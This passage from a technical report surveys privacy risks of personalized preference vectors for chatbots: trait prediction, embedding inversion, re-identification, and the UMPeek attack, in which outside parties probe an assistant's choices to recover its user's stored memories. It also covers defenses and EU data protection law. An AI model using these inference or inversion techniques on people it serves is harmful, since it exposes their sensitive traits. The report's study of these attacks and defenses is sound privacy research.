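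A safety limit does not stop every kind of manipulation. If a model recommends a company because that company planted a memory, the recommendation may be biased without being dangerous. Agreeing with a mistaken opinion may also carry little measurable risk. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore suggests leaving the profile out when a task calls for correcting facts or disagreeing. Developers could likewise let a vector control length and tone but not factual claims. The boundary between tone and factual claims is not always clear, since a reassuring tone can make a risky investment sound safe.

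These limits also do little to stop an operator who can change them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors can look them up instead of inferring them from conversations.

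## What the vector reveals about the person

A vector can reveal information about a person even when there are limits on what it can change. Someone who obtains the stored numbers may be able to predict the person's politics or religion, or recognize the same person in another database. The chatbot's answers may also reveal things about the person to someone who never sees the numbers.

### Predicting traits from the stored numbers

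A vector that predicts a person's unseen choices can also predict their answers to questions nobody asked them. *VISTA*'s vectors improved predictions of held-out answers to the World Values Survey, which covers religion and politics. Anyone with one of those vectors and the matching value model could use them to guess the person's answers on both subjects, and a more faithful vector would reveal more about such sensitive views.

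In the best-known early demonstration, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) started from a table of Facebook users and 55,000 Likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they reduced it to 100 components with singular value decomposition, which also gives PReF its starting weights. Each user's 100 numbers were therefore very similar to a preference vector. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the study covered more than 58,000 people and predicted sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes correctly in over 80% of cases. Its predictions of personality were weaker, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43.

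The 80% figure is an AUC, so given one person from each group, the model can tell which is which 80% of the time. Labeling a single person is harder, especially if the trait is rare, because then most of the people a test flags may not have it.

Later work extended the list of traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a model that was trained on Likes and predicted people's religion and political views from their search queries.

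Recommender systems offer a closer parallel, because they store a vector for each user. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained three recommenders on people's film ratings and listening histories, without using anyone's gender or age. They then trained a classifier on the vectors and real traits of 80% of the users, and used it to predict the traits of the other 20% from their vectors.

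| Trait | Guessing | Predicted from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, film ratings | 50% | 70–75% |
| Age group, film ratings | 33% | 57–62% |
| Gender, music | 50% | 62–68% |
| Age group, music | 33% | 33–34% |

These figures average the accuracy within each group, so a classifier cannot score well by always guessing the larger group. The vectors for music listeners revealed nothing about age, so the risk depends on the data as well as the method. An attacker also needs to know the traits of some users, but many people state their gender or age publicly.

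Developers might try to delete a trait, such as gender, from the vector. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) tested this on vectors that identify people by their voice, gaze, walk or typing. The vectors from every model it examined could be used to predict gender better than chance. In voice vectors, the information about gender lay in separate directions, which a program could remove while leaving the rest intact. In typing vectors, the same numbers encoded both identity and gender, so removing the information about gender also damaged the information that identified the person. Preference vectors could have the same problem. If women in some population like longer answers than men do, a program cannot hide gender completely without discarding some information about the length people prefer.

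An operator can also ask questions to learn a trait. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) shows that a recommender built on weighted sums can learn a private trait quickly, without worsening its recommendations, by choosing which items a user rates next. PReF and *VISTA* also choose each question for the information its answer should provide. Users would have trouble noticing if an operator aimed those questions at their religion instead of their taste in answers.

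Vectors computed from chatbot choices probably reveal less at present. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not help predict real people's unseen choices, so those weights are unlikely to reveal much about stable traits. They may still record a person's past choices. The corrected version of LoRe reproduced nearly all the choices it was trained on, although some of that information may be stored in the shared basis functions instead of in people's weights.

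### Recovering the original text

Attackers can sometimes recover the original text from an embedding, which researchers call embedding inversion. Companies often store embeddings in search databases, sometimes assuming that nobody can read them. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes tested this assumption on three embedding models in November 2026.

The attacker in these tests has a stolen embedding and can run the model that produced it on other texts. One network, trained on millions of web passages, guesses the original text from the embedding. A second network compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the guess, up to five times.

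| Embedding model | Numbers per text | Health-related instructions recovered | General instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The table counts only exact recoveries, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. All the texts were between 60 and 80 characters long. The health-related texts were ordinary requests containing words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not medical records. Stock phrases may have made them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered a name or a diagnosis when it missed the exact wording.

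A preference vector combines many texts and choices, which makes it harder to invert. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* that even single sentences can share an embedding, because embedding models pool information from all the words. However, they confirmed that an attack could still recover coherent sentences.

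Nobody could reconstruct Maria's conversations from the weight on length in her preference vector. She picked the long answer in 4 of 20 pairs, which gave a weight of −1.39. Any of the 4,845 possible sets of 4 pairs would have given the same weight, whatever the answers said.

VPL's vectors offer less protection. They can have as many entries as Mistral's embeddings and be computed from as few as two choices. Training rewards the encoder only for information that helps predict choices, but the UltraFeedback-P tests used no KL penalty, so nothing in training pushed the encoder to discard other details of the text. The inversion studies tested text embeddings, not preference vectors, so whether an attacker could recover those details is an open question.

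Recovering the choices is easier if the attacker knows the questions. Ten comparisons have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. An attacker who also has the encoder could compute the vector for each set and look for the closest match to the person's vector. A fixed questionnaire is therefore riskier in this respect than a free conversation. Leaks from the shared part of the system can also expose people. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) found that when an attacker can identify an item in a recommender from its vector, information about the users who chose it can leak too.

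Text profiles and written histories have a similar weakness. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders that put a person's history, age and gender in a language model's prompt. The attacker intercepts the model's scores for possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the final answer. At best, the attack recovered nearly 65% of the items in the history and got age and gender right in 87% of cases.

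### Recognizing the same person

A vector can identify someone even if it has no name attached. Picking out one person from eight billion takes 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Suppose a vector has 32 entries, and an attacker looks only at whether each is positive or negative. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns of signs. If both signs are equally common and the entries are independent, roughly two people in the world would share each pattern.

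Recognition requires a second vector to compare with the first, for example one computed from the same person's choices on another service. The two will not match perfectly, because people choose inconsistently and each service sees different choices. If a sign differs between the two vectors with probability e, it provides only

$$I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits of information.

| Chance that a sign matches | Bits from 32 signs | People who remain, out of eight billion |
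|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2 |
| 99% | 29.4 | 11 |
| 90% | 17.0 | 61,000 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 120 million |

Correlation between entries lowers these numbers further. If the 32 entries came in 16 pairs that always had the same sign, they would provide at most 16 bits. An entry also provides less information when most people share the same sign. If 90% of people share it, the sign provides an average of 0.47 bits, even when it is perfectly reliable.

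But real entries have sizes as well as signs, which adds information, and an attacker rarely has to search the whole world's population. Finding one user among a million takes 20 bits, and finding one employee in a company of a thousand takes 10. At a 90% match rate, 32 signs would be enough to identify the employee and would narrow the million users down to about eight.

Vectors estimated from a handful of chatbot conversations would probably be nearly useless for recognizing a person, since Chen, Zheng and Zhu found almost no correlation between weights estimated from two halves of the same person's PRISM conversations. Survey answers are more consistent, so they should make recognition easier. If two databases hold copies of the same vector, this noise doesn't matter, because a list of 32 long decimals is practically unique and works like a serial number even if it doesn't reflect the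 person's taste.

### What the chatbot's answers give away

Personalization changes how a chatbot behaves, so its behavior is evidence about the person it serves. Advertising has the same problem, and *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used ordinary AI models to reconstruct people's private traits from the ads they were shown over short periods.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a similar attack, called UMPeek, on AI assistants that deal with others, such as colleagues or a travel company, on their user's behalf. The attacker is one of these outside parties, who can send ordinary requests and see the assistant's replies and visible actions, but cannot ask what it remembers or reach its stored data.

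The UMPeek attack looks for choices that a request left open. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant recommends vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the restaurants may simply be good. A different task that leaves diet open, such as ordering catering, helps distinguish these explanations. UMPeek keeps a conclusion only if the assistant's choices support it and none contradict it.

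Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on nearly 49,000 cases across four benchmarks and three memory systems. They scored each attack from 0 to 1, deducting for true facts it missed and false ones it added. UMPeek scored 0.619, more than six times the 0.100 of the strongest earlier attack. Much of the improvement came from choosing the requests carefully. On a smaller set of cases, a fixed series of about 15 follow-up requests scored 0.281, compared with 0.651 when UMPeek chose them.

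The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests per case, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. The tests used only 20 facts per service, all about invented users, and Li and colleagues first confirmed that the service had stored each one. The scores therefore measure how easily stored facts leak, not how many facts an attacker would find about a real person.

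UMPeek has been tested only on stored memories, such as notes and records, but it does not depend on how an assistant stores information. A preference vector that changes an assistant's choices would create the same kind of evidence about the person. The vector should reveal less when it has little influence on those choices. *VISTA*'s steered model did only slightly better with a person's own vector than with a stranger's, so a single answer would reveal very little, though evidence could build up over many answers.

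Li and colleagues also tried three defenses. PrivacyChecker checks whether a response discloses something inappropriate. The Theory-of-Mind defense assesses what the other person could do with it. Counterfactual control compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without personal information, and withholds choices once the accumulated difference passes a limit.

| Defense | Average recovery | Task score, PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
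|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After 16 follow-up requests, recovery was about 65% of its undefended level under PrivacyChecker and about 90% under the Theory-of-Mind defense. Counterfactual control prevented much more recovery but made the assistant less useful than the Theory-of-Mind defense did on all four benchmarks. No setting of its limit both stopped the leak and kept the assistant's full performance. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal a user's diet also get the user a suitable meal.

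### Keeping choices on the device

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each person's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to this arrangement.

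The method protects the raw choices but not the vector. After each round, a device sends the server its average vector and variance, 32 numbers each. The server groups users by their vectors and sends the vectors of one round's participants to the devices in the next round. This is the information needed to predict a person's traits, so whoever runs the server could try to predict them, and other participants would receive some of it too.

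Koo and colleagues simulated clients who cared only about helpfulness or only about harmlessness, and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. With Gemma-2B and 10 clients, the trained model won 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness. With 100 clients, who each had less data, it won 60% and 92%. A shared federated model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 52% with 10 clients to 43% with 100. Each round took 18% longer than with a standard federated method. Koo and colleagues did not train the same model on pooled data, so we don't know how much quality is lost by keeping choices on devices.

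If the vector were stored only on the person's device, the device could still use it to rerank several answers from the server. The server would have to generate those answers without information about the person's taste, and the person's next message would still give away something about that taste if it revealed which answer they had seen.

### Training without names

Developers could instead collect choices without recording who made them. Kalra and colleagues propose a method that can work with such data. For each pair of options, it subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. It then uses PCA to find the main directions in which these differences vary. These directions serve as basis functions, which the method weights for each new user.

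They compared versions with and without identities on simulated control tasks. Across six tests, the version without identities predicted an average of 83% of held-out choices, compared with 88% for the version with them. The loss was much larger when they trained a robot to do what each user wanted in a kitchen:

| Possible kitchen tasks | Accuracy with identities | Accuracy without | Success with identities | Success without |
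|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| Three | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |
| Four | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

The two versions also summarize the robot's movements differently, so missing identities may not explain the whole gap. The simulated users had firm, distinct goals, whereas anonymous choices from real people reflect both different tastes and inconsistency.

This approach protects the people who supply training data, because the developer never builds a vector for any of them, but a new user still gets one. Removing names from chatbot data also protects people only partly, since they may mention their employer or illness in the conversation.

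### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on one part of the data. A training program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in that part and any set of possible results S,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and requires more noise. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing the protected part makes any result at most about 11% more likely.

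The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on whether it covers a single choice or all of a person's choices. If ε is 0.1 for a single choice, the guarantee for someone who made 20 choices weakens to ε = 2, which allows their data to make a result up to 7.4 times as likely. User-level protection treats all of a person's choices as one unit, so it hides whether they took part at all.

User-level protection suits the parts of a system that everyone shares, such as an encoder or basis functions, but it conflicts with the purpose of a personal vector, which is to depend on the person. Suppose a device protects a vector by randomly flipping some of its signs before sending them to the server. At ε = 1, it can send a single sign correctly 73% of the time. If 32 signs split that ε equally, each is correct only 50.8% of the time, and the vector is almost pure noise.

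Differential privacy also does not rule out trait prediction. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021) explains that private recommenders aim to hide individual records, such as one film rating, and argues that private traits need separate protection. A model can learn a general link between taste and politics without depending much on any one person, and an attacker can then use that link to guess the politics of someone whose tastes they know.

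Measurements of how much privacy defenses worsen a system's output come from recommenders, not from preference vectors for chatbots. Feng and colleagues report that defenses added after training noticeably worsen recommendations. When they added noise to users' vectors, the accuracy of gender predictions from film ratings fell from 75% to 44% for one recommender and from 70% to 43% for another, but only from 75% to 73% for the third. The figures below 50% overstate the protection, because an attacker who is right 43% of the time can reverse every guess and be right 57% of the time.

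Their own method, RAID, works during training and makes the vectors of different groups follow the same distribution. It reduced the accuracy of gender predictions to 50% for all three recommenders, on both films and music. However, each protected trait needs its own extra training goal, and developers need to know that trait for some users, so they cannot use RAID to hide traits they have not thought of or do not record.

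### Data protection law

In the European Union, computing a preference vector for an identifiable person is profiling. Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as "personal preferences". Replacing the person's name with an account number does not change this if someone can still link the number to the person.

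Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A Lithuanian law required some people in publicly funded jobs to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

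The same reasoning could cover a preference vector from which a company can deduce someone's religion, even if nobody asked about it. But a partner's name supports a much firmer conclusion than a vector that predicts a trait correctly 70% of the time, and the judgment sets no minimum accuracy for an inference.

The EU is now revising these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. A company that held vectors without names might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The member states agreed on their own position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the person's name (White, *EU member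 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Their position would also allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards.

The European Parliament still had to agree on its position before negotiations could begin, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In mid-November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned, so the current definitions of personal data and profiling remained in force.
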